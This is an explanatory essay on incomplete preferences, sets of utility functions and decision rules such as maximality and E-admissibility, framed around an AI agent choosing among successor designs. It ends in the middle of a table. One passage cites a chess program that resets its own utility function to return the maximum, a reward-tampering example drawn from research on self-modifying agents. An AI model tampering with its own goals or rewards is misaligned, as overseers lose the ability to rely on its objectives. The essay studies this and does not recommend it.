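# Incomplete preferences, sets of utility functions and the choice among many undominated successors

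## Incomplete preferences and the choice of a successor

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it prefers neither and does not regard the two as equally good. For example, someone might be unable to rank a career in law against a career in music, and still be unable to if the law firm raised its offer slightly. Standard decision theory assumes that a rational agent ranks every pair of options. Philosophers and economists who doubt this assumption have worked out how to describe agents that violate it, and what those agents may choose.

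An agent that can rewrite itself or build a replacement has to choose among possible successors. If its preferences are incomplete, it may find several candidates that no other candidate beats, but none that is best.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

A preference is an agent's comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines the usual terms from a single relation, weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. Two more relations follow from it.

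- The agent prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- The agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ∼ B, when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold. It then counts the two as equally good.

Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). They are transitive when A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. Neither property implies the other, since an agent can have transitive preferences without ranking every pair, or rank every pair and still have cyclic preferences. The agents considered from here on have transitive preferences and differ from the standard picture only in that their preferences are incomplete.

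When completeness fails for two options A and B, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, and the options are incomparable, or unranked. Philosophers have no settled word for this. Many say "incommensurable", and some of them reserve "incomparable" for the stronger condition that no positive value relation holds between two things. Here "incomparable" means only that the agent prefers neither option and does not count them as equal.

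Gaps in a ranking can have different origins. Some come from a lack of knowledge or reflection, and further thought would fill them in exactly one way. Others the agent might fill in several ways, and its present attitudes don't settle which. There may also be gaps that nobody can fill. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. If the agent just hasn't reflected enough, it can think for longer before it picks a successor, but the choice is harder when more thought does not help.

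### The small-improvement test

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because the agent has no preference in either case. They differ in how the agent responds to a small improvement in one of the options.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield's *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* gives an example in which your mother is in the path of a flood, your father is in the path of an avalanche, and you have time to save only one of them. You have no preference about which. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not to relatives of avalanche victims. You would rather save your father and have the counselling than save him without it, yet you still have no preference about which parent to save.

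This response shows that you did not regard the two rescues as equally good. On the definition that Bales and colleagues adapt from the philosopher John Broome, two things are equal in value only if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other. Saving your father with free counselling is better than saving him without it. If the two rescues were equally good, saving your father with counselling would also be better than saving your mother, and you would be rationally required to save your father for the sake of the counselling. Most people who had no preference to begin with would reject that conclusion, so they have to deny that the two rescues are equally good.

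In general, let A+ be a slightly improved version of A. If the agent has no preference between A and B, prefers A+ to A, and does not prefer A+ to B, then A and B are incomparable for that agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this argument back to Leonard Savage, who hinted at it in 1954. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit later used it for values as well as preferences, and the philosopher Ruth Chang named it the "Small Improvement Argument".

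The test also works when the stakes are low. Bales and colleagues also describe someone choosing between bowling and a picnic who learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The higher fare makes the picnic worse, but for some people it doesn't decide between the picnic and bowling. They warn against the word "indifferent" here because in ordinary speech it covers anyone who has no preference, whereas decision theorists use it for someone who finds the two options equally preferable. The ten-cent increase would make that person prefer bowling.

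Lack of preference is not transitive. The agent has no preference between A+ and B, and none between B and A, yet it prefers A+ to A. An ordinary utility function assigns one number to each option, so it cannot represent this pattern. The number for B would have to equal the numbers for both A and A+, since the agent has no preference in either pair, but the number for A+ has to be higher than the number for A. To represent an agent with incomplete preferences, theorists use a set of utility functions instead of one.

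Critics of the small-improvement argument can reply that one rescue is better but you cannot tell which, or that "better than" is vague, like "bald", and the hard cases are borderline. Chang holds that such options stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. These are serious disputes about value, but they matter less when the question is what a particular agent prefers. Even if one of two careers is in fact better, a person may not have a preference that reflects this. Options on a par still count as incomparable in the sense defined above, since the agent prefers neither and does not consider them equal.

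Incomplete preferences are also hard to detect from choices. If someone is made to choose between A and B and takes A, she may have preferred A, been indifferent, or had no ranking at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem for the data that developers use to fit AI systems to human values. The people who supply the data must generally say which of two alternatives they prefer, and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. The paper adds that this requirement can make a fully rational person look imperfectly rational. To detect incomplete preferences with the small-improvement test, an observer also needs at least the comparison with A+, and preferably a way for the person to decline to rank the options.

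### What a successor is

A successor is the agent that will act after the present agent has modified itself or built a replacement. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, treats these two cases as versions of one problem, because such an agent's future self is one more part of its environment. On this view, the agent must ensure in both cases that its successor shares its present goals.

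*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a formal model. In the usual model, an agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. In the paper's model, each action consists of what the agent does to the world and the policy that will choose its next action. A policy is a rule that takes the history so far and returns an action. In a variant, the agent selects a utility function instead of a policy, and the later agent does whatever that function recommends. An agent leaves itself unchanged by selecting its current policy or utility function for the next step.

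Making no change is therefore also a choice of successor. The agent cannot step outside the decision by declining to modify itself, because its present design is one of the options and competes with the others. And since a successor matters for what it will bring about, the agent can compare successors in the way it compares anything else, by comparing what would happen under each. (The model is generous about what agents can do. It lets them make essentially any modification at any time, which real systems cannot.)

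An agent choosing a successor could judge the candidates by its own standards or by theirs. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judged each candidate by the candidate's own standards could give itself a trivial goal and rate the result highly. In their example, a chess-playing program finds a bug in its interface and resets its utility function to return the maximum whatever happens.

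In this model, though, the present agent has a single utility function, and its best action is the one with the highest expected value. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no such action.

### Where the question arises

Several writers on AI have argued that capable agents would not stay in that condition. Omohundro (2008) claimed that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Omohundro (2009), the transcript of a short talk in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains the reasoning more plainly. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return, and a system able to inspect its own design would want to remove every such weakness unless the repair took too many resources. His example is a traveller who drives in circles because he prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and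 Chicago to Memphis. These preferences violate transitivity, but preferences can be incomplete without forming a cycle, so the example does not apply to the agents described here. *Why Not Subagents?* does address such agents. It claims that they will tend to bind or modify themselves in ways that fill the gaps in their preferences, but readers of the essay disputed this at once.

Doubts about completeness predate this debate by decades. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a version of expected utility theory that does not assume that every pair of alternatives is comparable. He doubted that completeness describes people accurately and found it hard to accept even as a standard for them, since a person may face comparisons too hypothetical or too complex to judge honestly. Bales and colleagues argue that a finite mind cannot hold coherent preferences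 over infinitely many possible outcomes, and that a theory meant to guide finite agents should not require it to.

One tradition holds that a gap in preferences is a defect that a competent agent would repair, and the other holds that it is not irrational. The two conflict directly when an agent chooses its successor, because the agent can then repair the gap.

### Five designs

For example, an agent might want more health and more knowledge, but not count any gain in one as making up for a loss of the other. It can install any one of five successor designs, and it knows for certain how much health and knowledge each would achieve.

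| Successor | Health | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 3 |

The agent counts one design as at least as good as another exactly when it achieves at least as much health and at least as much knowledge. By this rule, the agent ranks only one of the ten pairs in the table. It ranks C above E, because C achieves more health (7 to 3) and more knowledge (6 to 3). In every other pair, one design achieves more health and the other more knowledge. Among A, B, C and D, A achieves the most health and the least knowledge, while B achieves the most knowledge and the least health, so the agent ranks neither against any other design in this group. C and D are unranked because D achieves more health (9 to 7) and C achieves more knowledge (6 to 1). E is unranked against A and D, which achieve more health but less knowledge, and against B, which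 achieves more knowledge but less health.

The small-improvement test confirms that these are gaps in the agent's preferences, not ties. If A is improved to (11, 0), the new design is better than A but still achieves less knowledge than B, so the agent still does not rank it against B. An agent that trades health for knowledge at one for one gives A and B a total of 10 each and is indifferent between them, so the extra unit of health would make it prefer the improved A to B.

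The agent in the example is an extreme case. It would not rank A against a design that gave up one unit of health for a million units of knowledge, and few people are so unwilling to trade. A more realistic agent would accept some exchange rates, refuse others, and be uncertain about a range in between. But the extreme agent's rankings are easy to check by eye.

Incomplete preferences do not always make a choice difficult. Someone who prefers one of five objects to each of the rest can take it without comparing the other four with one another. But none of the five designs is at least as good as all the others. C, for example, is at least as good as E, but not at least as good as A, B or D. If a choice is justified only when the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative, the agent may not install any of the designs, which leaves it with no permissible option, because the table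 lists everything it can do. Theorists have proposed more lenient rules, including maximality and E-admissibility, which do not always permit the same options.

How many of the five designs are permissible choices for the agent? If more than one is, is there a fault in either the agent's preferences or the theory that permits several answers?

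## How a set of utility functions represents incomplete preferences

Each column in the table of five designs is a utility function, one scoring the designs by health and the other by knowledge. An option's value vector is the list of its scores on the functions in the set. C has the value vector (7, 6) and E has (3, 3). A set of functions is a multi-utility representation of an agent's preferences if one option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a score. An option is dominated when another available option scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one, so C dominates E.

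The preferences in that example came from the two utility functions. Theorists usually start with the preferences and ask whether any set of utility functions represents them.

### Aumann's single function

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about complete preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. If an agent ranks every pair of lotteries, and its rankings are transitive and satisfy the independence and continuity axioms (both explained below), then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

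Aumann dropped completeness and kept a single utility function, but weakened the conditions on it. The function must give p a higher expected utility than q whenever the agent prefers p to q, and the same expected utility whenever the agent is indifferent. If the agent doesn't rank p and q, either may have the higher expected utility, or the two may be equal.

Health plus knowledge is a function of this kind. It gives A, B, C, D and E the scores 10, 10, 13, 10 and 6, so it matches the agent's one preference, for C over E. Health plus twice knowledge also matches that preference, with scores of 10, 20, 19, 11 and 9, but it ranks B highest instead of C.

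Maximising an Aumann function always leads to an option that no other available option beats, since a better option would have a higher score. But the function does not determine the preferences. The scores 10, 10, 13, 10 and 6 fit both the agent in the example and an agent with complete preferences that trades health for knowledge one for one. The second agent prefers C to A, but the first does not rank them.

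Aumann reported in 1964 that Theorem B in his original paper was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as health and knowledge do here, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

### The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok

*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) replaces the single utility function with a set of utility functions. An earlier version with the same title, written under the pen name Manolo Sr. (2002), traces the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern. They had conceded that completeness is doubtful and expected a theory without it to involve "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but never worked one out.

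The theorem assumes that preferences over lotteries are transitive, that each lottery is at least as good as itself, and that two further axioms hold.

- **Independence.** If p ≽ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r for every lottery r and every λ strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not upset the comparison.
- **Continuity.** If the lotteries p₁, p₂, … approach p, the lotteries q₁, q₂, … approach q, and pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, then p ≽ q.

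The outcomes must also form a compact metric space, a technical condition that any finite list of outcomes meets. Preferences of this kind satisfy the two axioms if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to u. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.)

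The formula determines how any pair p and q is related. The agent is indifferent between them when every function gives them equal expected utility. It prefers p to q when no function gives p lower expected utility and at least one gives it higher. If one function ranks p higher and another ranks q higher, the two are incomparable. The set therefore identifies which pairs are incomparable, which a single Aumann function cannot do.

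With complete preferences, a utility function is unique up to its zero point and its unit. For incomplete preferences, Dubra and colleagues show that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone. The cone contains every function that can be made from those in the set by multiplying them by non-negative numbers, adding them together, adding constants and taking limits. So {health, knowledge} represents the same preferences as {health, knowledge, health + knowledge} and {1,000 × health, knowledge + 5}. The set {health, health + knowledge} represents different preferences. It gives A the value vector (10, 10) and D the value vector (9, 10), so A dominates D, although the original agent does not rank the two.

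Scores on different utility functions therefore share no common unit. If an agent scores 7 on health and 6 on knowledge, its preferences don't imply that it has more health than knowledge, because multiplying the health function by a thousand would leave those preferences unchanged. Anyone who adds the functions together has to choose a scale for each one first.

Both axioms exclude some agents that one might expect the theorem to cover. For example, an agent with lexicographic preferences that always puts health first, and considers knowledge only to break ties, violates continuity. If options are written as (health, knowledge), the agent prefers (10 + 1/n, 0) to (10, 5) for every positive integer n, but prefers (10, 5) to the limit, (10, 0). *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) shows that the standard construction of a set of continuous functions is impossible for a set of lexicographic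 preferences.

Independence is more controversial. It implies that the agent prefers an even chance of A or B to E for certain, since the lottery has the expected value vector (5, 5) and E has (3, 3). Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, finds this hard to accept, since the agent will end up with A or B and prefers neither to E. He proposes that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second, and he develops a consistent theory that keeps this principle and gives up independence. An agent that follows his theory has no representation of the kind that Dubra and colleagues describe.

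### Why such a set exists

The proof represents each lottery as a list of probabilities. Subtracting lottery q from lottery p gives a direction of change, and the preferences determine which directions count as improvements.

The proof first shows that common components cancel. By independence, if p ≽ q, the preference still holds after r is mixed into both in the same proportion. Conversely, suppose that λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r for some positive λ, and let α be the largest weight on p and q for which the comparison holds. Continuity guarantees that a largest weight exists. By independence, the comparison also holds at the weight 2α/(1 + α), which is bigger than α unless α is 1. So α must be 1, where the mixtures are just p and q, and therefore p ≽ q.

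With mixing and cancelling both available, only the direction of a change matters. If r ≽ s and p − q points the same way as r − s, then p ≽ q, whatever the starting points and however long the steps. The improving directions therefore form a cone, because stretching or shrinking an improvement leaves it an improvement. The cone is convex, because two improvements added together make another. It is also closed, since continuity makes the limit of a series of improvements an improvement too. (With infinitely many outcomes, closedness is the hard step, and this is where the proof uses compactness.)

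If p ≽ q fails, the direction p − q lies outside the cone. Because the cone is closed and convex, there is a flat surface through the origin with the cone on one side and p − q strictly on the other. This surface corresponds to a linear function that is never negative on the cone and is negative at p − q. A linear function of probabilities multiplies each outcome's probability by a number and adds the results, so it is an expected utility with those numbers as the outcomes' utilities.

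This function gives p a lower expected utility than q and is consistent with all the agent's preferences. The set U consists of all the functions that are never negative on the cone. Each function defines a half-space, and the cone is the intersection of these half-spaces.

For the agent that cares about health and knowledge, the improving directions are those that lose neither, which form the upper right quarter of the plane. This quarter is the intersection of two half-planes, one for each utility function. The change from E to A is (7, −3), which falls outside the quarter because it reduces knowledge by 3.

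Suppose another agent is more willing to trade and accepts the loss of one unit of either good for a gain of at least two units of the other. Its improving directions form a wider cone, defined by the functions 2 × health + knowledge and health + 2 × knowledge.

| Successor | 2 × health + knowledge | health + 2 × knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 19 |
| D | 19 | 11 |
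| E | 9 | 9 |

C now dominates A, D and E, and A, B and D each dominate E as well. This agent ranks six of the ten pairs, while the first agent ranked only one. A wider cone represents more preferences and leaves fewer utility functions in the set. Nau (2006) points out in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, for finitely many states and outcomes, that complete preferences are the limit, where the cone fills half the space and only one function remains (up to scale).

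### Functions that tie where the agent has a preference

A sixth design, F, achieves 10 units of health but destroys one unit of knowledge, so its value vector is (10, −1). The agent prefers A, at (10, 0), to F because A achieves as much health without destroying any knowledge. But the utility function that counts only health ranks A and F joint first among the six designs. An agent that picked a function from its own set and maximised it could therefore choose F, even though it prefers A.

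*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) shows that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose a compact set of functions represents an agent's preferences by the formula of Dubra and colleagues, and whenever the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, every function in the set ranks it higher. Then the preferences are either complete or trivial, where trivial means that the agent never strictly prefers one lottery to another. The formula ensures that weak preferences are preserved in the limit. Compactness and the agreement of every function with every strict preference ensure that strict preferences also survive small enough changes to the lotteries. An older theorem by David Schmeidler implies that non-trivial preferences can have both properties only if they are complete.

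One could instead drop the requirement that the set be compact. The set could then contain every function of the form health + ε × knowledge or knowledge + ε × health, with ε strictly between 0 and 1. Each function scores A above F. Together they represent the same preferences as before, because a loss of health outweighs any given gain in knowledge once ε is small enough. The set is not compact because it omits health alone but contains functions arbitrarily close to it.

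Because of the missing function, an undominated option can also maximize no function in the set. Suppose the designs form a smooth range along the quarter circle where health² + knowledge² = 100. Nothing dominates the design at (10, 0), so the agent has no reason to reject it. Yet for any positive ε, some design a little further along the curve scores higher on health + ε × knowledge, and (0, 10) scores higher on all the functions of the other form. Evren constructs cases in which undominated options of this kind are dense among all lotteries, so that there is one arbitrarily close to any lottery.

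He therefore changes the formula. In his representation the agent prefers p to q when every function in the set gives p a strictly higher expected utility, and it is indifferent when every function gives them the same. Preferences have a representation of this form, with a compact set, if they meet these conditions:

- They are transitive, and independence holds for strict preference and for indifference.
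- The agent prefers at least one lottery to another, and any strict preference survives small enough changes to either lottery.
- If some lotteries better than q come arbitrarily close to p, and so do some lotteries worse than q, the agent is indifferent between p and q.

Every function in the set respects all the agent's preferences, so any option that maximises one of them is undominated. If the available lotteries form a convex set and the set of functions is also convex, every undominated option maximises some function in the set. Once the functions' scales are fixed, any two sets that represent the same preferences have the same closed convex hull.

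But under Evren's formula the agent no longer prefers A to F. With health and knowledge as the two functions, A is strictly better only on knowledge, so the pair is left unranked. The formula would not even rank (11, 0) above (10, 0). Evren admits that this is a disadvantage for working out what the agent should prefer, but thinks it acceptable for calculating what the agent might choose. The disadvantage is smaller for an agent that makes some trades. If its functions are health + 0.01 × knowledge and knowledge + 0.01 × health, then A beats F on both (10 to 9.99, and 0.1 to −0.9), and the two formulas disagree only about trades at exactly one hundred to one. For the extreme agent of the original example, the formula of Dubra and colleagues fits better.

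### Gaps in belief

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what each successor would do, or at least the odds, but it may not. Suppose one design achieves 10 units of health if a new treatment works and none otherwise, while another achieves 4 units either way. An agent that cares only about health, and puts the chance of success between 0.3 and 0.6, expects between 3 and 6 units from the first design. Because 4 falls within that range, the agent cannot rank the two designs, even though its values are settled.

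The economist Truman Bewley modelled such agents in 1986 with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. His agent prefers one option to another when the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls this "indecisiveness in beliefs" and contrasts it with "indecisiveness in tastes", where the agent has one probability distribution and many utility functions. The paper gives axioms for the second model and shows that a partial form of completeness, together with independence and continuity, characterises the two models jointly.

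An agent can be undecided about both probabilities and utilities. The natural representation is then a set of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function, and the agent prefers an option when every pair favours it. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) developed this approach and found that the set of pairs has an awkward shape.

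One of their examples, which Nau also discusses, has two states of the world and three outcomes. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The example uses two pairs, each consisting of a probability and a utility function. The first pair gives state 1 a probability of 0.1 and the middle outcome a utility of 0.1. The second gives them 0.3 and 0.4. Let X yield, in state 1, a 50% chance of the middle outcome and a 23% chance of the best one, and in state 2 a 3% chance of the best one. Let Y yield a 50% chance of the middle outcome in state 2. Both otherwise yield the worst outcome. X has a higher expected utility than Y under both pairs. One might expect a convex set to include the pair halfway between them, with a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 0.25, but under that pair Y has the higher expected utility.

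| Probability of state 1 | Utility of middle outcome | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.150 | 0.140 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.100 |

X has higher expected utility under both original pairs, but Y has higher expected utility under their average. This happens because expected utility multiplies probability by utility, and the product of two averages generally differs from the average of two products.

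Averaging the products of probability and utility instead always preserves shared preferences. Halfway between the two original pairs, the middle outcome contributes 0.065 in state 1 and 0.185 in state 2. Dividing by the averaged probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 gives it a utility of 0.325 in state 1 and about 0.231 in state 2. The outcome's utility now depends on the state, so the result is not a pair of one probability function and one utility function. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that if two pairs differ in both beliefs and values, and rank at least two prizes the same way, no third pair agrees with all the strict preferences they share, so the set consists of two isolated points. This also limits compromises between people.

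The proof sketched earlier depends on convexity, so it does not carry over directly to pairs. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead extend the agent's preferences step by step. Nau first obtains a convex set by allowing utilities to depend on the state, then asks which of its members are genuine pairs, with utilities that do not depend on the state. The usual axiom that values do not depend on the state guarantees only that there is at least one. In one of his examples, a lottery has an expected utility of at least 0.564 according to every pair that fits the agent's stated preferences, but the usual axioms guarantee only 0.5. Nau closes this gap with a stronger version of the axiom. Riella's *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty* (2015) gives axioms on weak preference for representations with many probability distributions and many utilities. Earlier work by Tsogbadral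 Galaabaatar and Edi Karni had started from strict preference.

### Are the functions subagents?

We can imagine each utility function as a subagent within the larger agent. In the example, one subagent would want health and the other knowledge, and each could veto any change it considered worse. The larger agent would prefer C to E because neither subagent would object to switching from E to C. It would not rank A against B because one subagent would object to a switch in either direction.

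This describes the formula accurately. Evren compares the kind of agent that Dubra and colleagues describe to a coalition whose members respect the Pareto rule, under which a change is an improvement if it helps someone and harms nobody. Sometimes the reading is literal, as with the bargaining coalitions that Manolo Sr. mentions, where the decision-maker is a group and each member has its own utility function.

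However, a veto requires something the formula doesn't include, a default that stays in place when a subagent objects. If the agent now runs design A and considers B, the health subagent blocks the change and A remains. If the agent had started with B, the knowledge subagent would have blocked the change to A. The agent's preferences are the same in both cases. They don't depend on which design it already has, and they permit either one. Favouring the status quo is one way to act when preferences don't settle the choice, but it needs a separate argument.

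The agent's preferences don't determine the number of subagents either, since two functions, three or infinitely many can represent the same preferences. Evren proposes a stricter standard, under which a function counts as one of the agent's "selves" only if maximising it always leads to an option that the agent might choose. Health fails this test because maximising it could lead to F, which the agent would not choose. Every function in Evren's own formula passes, so he presents his theorem as a "multi-self" representation.

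Nor does a system with real subagents always have a multi-utility representation. Three modules that decide by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Such preferences are not transitive, and no set of utility functions represents them under either formula. The reading works for modules that decide by unanimity, and one would have to find out by other means whether a given system has any. (Whether subagents of this kind would strike deals with one another, and so fill the gaps, is a further question.)

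### Small sets, large sets and the agent's design

Some theorists describe an agent by all its completions. A completion is a complete ranking that keeps every preference the agent already has and fills in the missing ones. Seidenfeld and colleagues, for example, characterise incomplete preferences by their coherent completions.

For the agent in the example, the smallest set and the set of completions share no members. Health is not a completion, because it ties A with F, and knowledge fails in a similar way. The completions that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are the infinitely many weighted sums of health and knowledge in which both weights are positive. Both sets leave the same pairs unranked, but they differ on questions about individual functions, such as which designs come first or joint first on at least one function. F comes joint first on health, but every completion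 ranks it below A.

The axioms for lotteries also rule out most completions. Without lotteries, any ranking of the original five designs that puts C above E is a completion, and 60 such rankings have no ties. Weighted sums of health and knowledge produce only eight of these. The other 52 respect the agent's one preference among the designs, but no expected utility function can produce any of them and also respect the agent's preferences among lotteries over the designs.

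Agents that work differently inside can have the same representation. One program could store two scores for each design and compare them one at a time. Another could store a table of approved comparisons and no scores, and a third could search through thousands of weighted sums and report a preference only when they all agreed. If the three made the same comparisons, the theorem would assign them the same cone and the same sets of functions. It also would not distinguish an agent that had never thought about the exchange rate between health and knowledge from one that had thought about it for years and concluded that there was none.

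## The decision rules: maximality, E-admissibility and their rivals

A multi-utility representation records which pairs of options an agent ranks. To choose a successor, the agent also needs a decision rule, which sorts the available options into permitted and forbidden ones. An option is required if it is the only one permitted.

None of the five designs is at least as good as all the others, so the agent needs a weaker rule than "choose an optimal option". In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Isaac Levi argues that someone with unresolved conflicts between values can act rationally without choosing an optimal option, as long as the option they choose is what he calls "admissible". Theorists disagree about which options are admissible.

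### Maximality and E-admissibility

Maximality permits an option if the agent prefers no other single available option to it. Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) traces the rule to Amartya Sen's 1970 book on social choice and to Peter Walley, who applied it in 1991 to agents with a set of probability distributions. The agent in the example prefers C to E and ranks no other pair, so maximality forbids E and permits A, B, C and D.

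E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") permits an option only if at least one function in the set ranks it first, or tied for first, among all the available options. The statistician I. J. Good stated a version of the rule, and Levi has been its main defender since 1974. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues find a precursor in Savage's 1954 discussion of group decisions.

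The options E-admissibility permits depend on which utility functions are in the set. Suppose the set contains every weighted sum of health and knowledge, with weight w on health and 1 − w on knowledge, where w ranges from 0 to 1.

| Successor | Weighted score | Ranks first when |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10w | w is at least 2/3 |
| B | 10 − 10w | w is at most 4/11 |
| C | 6 + w | w is between 4/11 and 2/3 |
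| D | 1 + 8w | never |
| E | 3 | never |

D scores higher than A only when w is below 1/2, and higher than C only when w is above 5/7, so it never comes first. It comes closest at w = 2/3, where it scores 6.33 and A and C both score about 6.67. With this set, E-admissibility permits A, B and C. If only the two original functions count, the rule permits A and B but not C, because A scores highest on health and B on knowledge.

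Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, define an option as maximal if, for each rival, some function ranks it at least as high as that rival. The function can be different for each rival. E-admissibility requires a single function that ranks the option at least as high as every rival. D ranks at least as high as A at a weight of 0.4 and at least as high as C at a weight of 0.8, but no single weight ranks it at least as high as both.

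Ties cause a small problem for both definitions. Design F matches A on health but destroys a unit of knowledge. It ties for first on health alone, so it would pass either test in this form. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, avoids such cases by removing dominated options before applying any other rule, which eliminates F because A dominates it.

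### Rules that compare scores on different functions

Maximin ranks options by their lowest score on any function in the set and permits the top-ranked ones. The lowest scores of A, B, C, D and E are 0, 0, 6, 1 and 3, so maximin permits only C. Adding the weighted sums to the set doesn't change this result, because an average of two scores can't be lower than both. Maximax, the optimistic counterpart, ranks options by their highest score and permits A and B, which both reach 10.

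Interval dominance forbids an option if its highest score is lower than the lowest score of some other option. A and B range from 0 to 10, D from 1 to 9, and C from 6 to 7, while E scores 3 on both functions. E's 3 is below C's lowest score of 6, so interval dominance forbids E and permits the other four.

All three rules compare a health score with a knowledge score. But the scores have no common unit, so maximin's verdict changes with the unit and zero point of each function:

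- With health measured in units ten times as large, C's value vector becomes (0.7, 6) and D's becomes (0.9, 1). The lowest scores are now 0.7 and 0.9, and maximin permits only D.
- With 10 added to every knowledge score, A's value vector becomes (10, 10) and maximin permits only A.
- With 10 added to every health score instead, B's becomes (10, 10) and maximin permits only B.

So maximin can require any of the four undominated designs, depending on conventions that have no basis in the agent's preferences. To use it, a designer would have to decide which level of health is as bad as a given level of knowledge, a comparison that the agent's preferences don't supply. The rule makes more sense when the gaps in those preferences come from uncertain probabilities, because the expected utilities under every distribution in the set are then calculated from the same utility function and share a scale.

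Maximality doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on whether each function ranks one option above another, not on how scores compare across functions. E-admissibility over every weighting doesn't have it either. Rescaling health only changes which value of w corresponds to which exchange rate, so A, B and C each still come first under some weighting and D comes first under none.

The share of weightings that favour each option does depend on the scale, however. Jansen and colleagues propose measuring how strongly an option is E-admissible by the size of the set of probability distributions that rank it first. Applied to weights, the idea gives A an interval of length 1/3, B about 0.36 and C about 0.30, which is almost an even split. If health is measured in units ten times as large, the lengths become about 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. One could not use them to break the tie between the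 designs without first choosing a scale. (For probabilities of real events, there is no such freedom.)

### Keeping the current design

Bewley added an assumption of inertia to his model of agents with unsettled beliefs. Under this status quo rule, an agent gives up what it has only for something it prefers. If the agent now runs E, the rule requires it to switch to C, the only design it prefers to E. If it now runs A, B, C or D, it must keep that design, because it prefers no other design to it. Two agents with the same preferences and menu may therefore have to adopt different successors because they started from different designs.

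The status quo rule needs a supplement when several improvements are available. An agent whose present design achieves nothing, at (0, 0), prefers all five designs to it. It could apply maximality to these improvements, which would again leave A, B, C and D. With this supplement, the status quo rule never permits anything that maximality forbids. If the agent stays put, it prefers no available option to its present design. If it moves, it chooses an improvement that is undominated among the improvements. That choice is also undominated among all the options, because any option the agent preferred to it would also be an improvement on the starting point.

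E-admissibility can contradict the status quo rule. Suppose an agent now runs D and prefers none of A, B and C to it. The status quo rule requires the agent to keep D, but E-admissibility over every weighting forbids D and requires a change to one of the other three. A defender of E-admissibility can reply that, at any exchange rate between health and knowledge, one of the three does better than D. But none of the three does better at every rate, so the agent must still abandon D without preferring any particular design to it.

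The rules give the following verdicts on the five designs, with maximin, maximax and interval dominance applied to the original scales.

| Rule | Permitted designs |
|---|---|
| Maximality | A, B, C, D |
| Interval dominance | A, B, C, D |
| E-admissibility, every weighting | A, B, C |
| E-admissibility, health and knowledge only | A, B |
| Maximin | C |
| Maximax | A, B |
| Status quo rule, agent now runs E | C |
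| Status quo rule, agent now runs D | D |

### Six gambles on a coin

Troffaes compares five of these rules (all but the status quo rule) in an example where they give five different answers. An agent must choose one of six gambles on a coin and knows only that the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The arithmetic is the same as for health and knowledge, with the probability of heads in place of the weight on health. The payoffs are in units of utility, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

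| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
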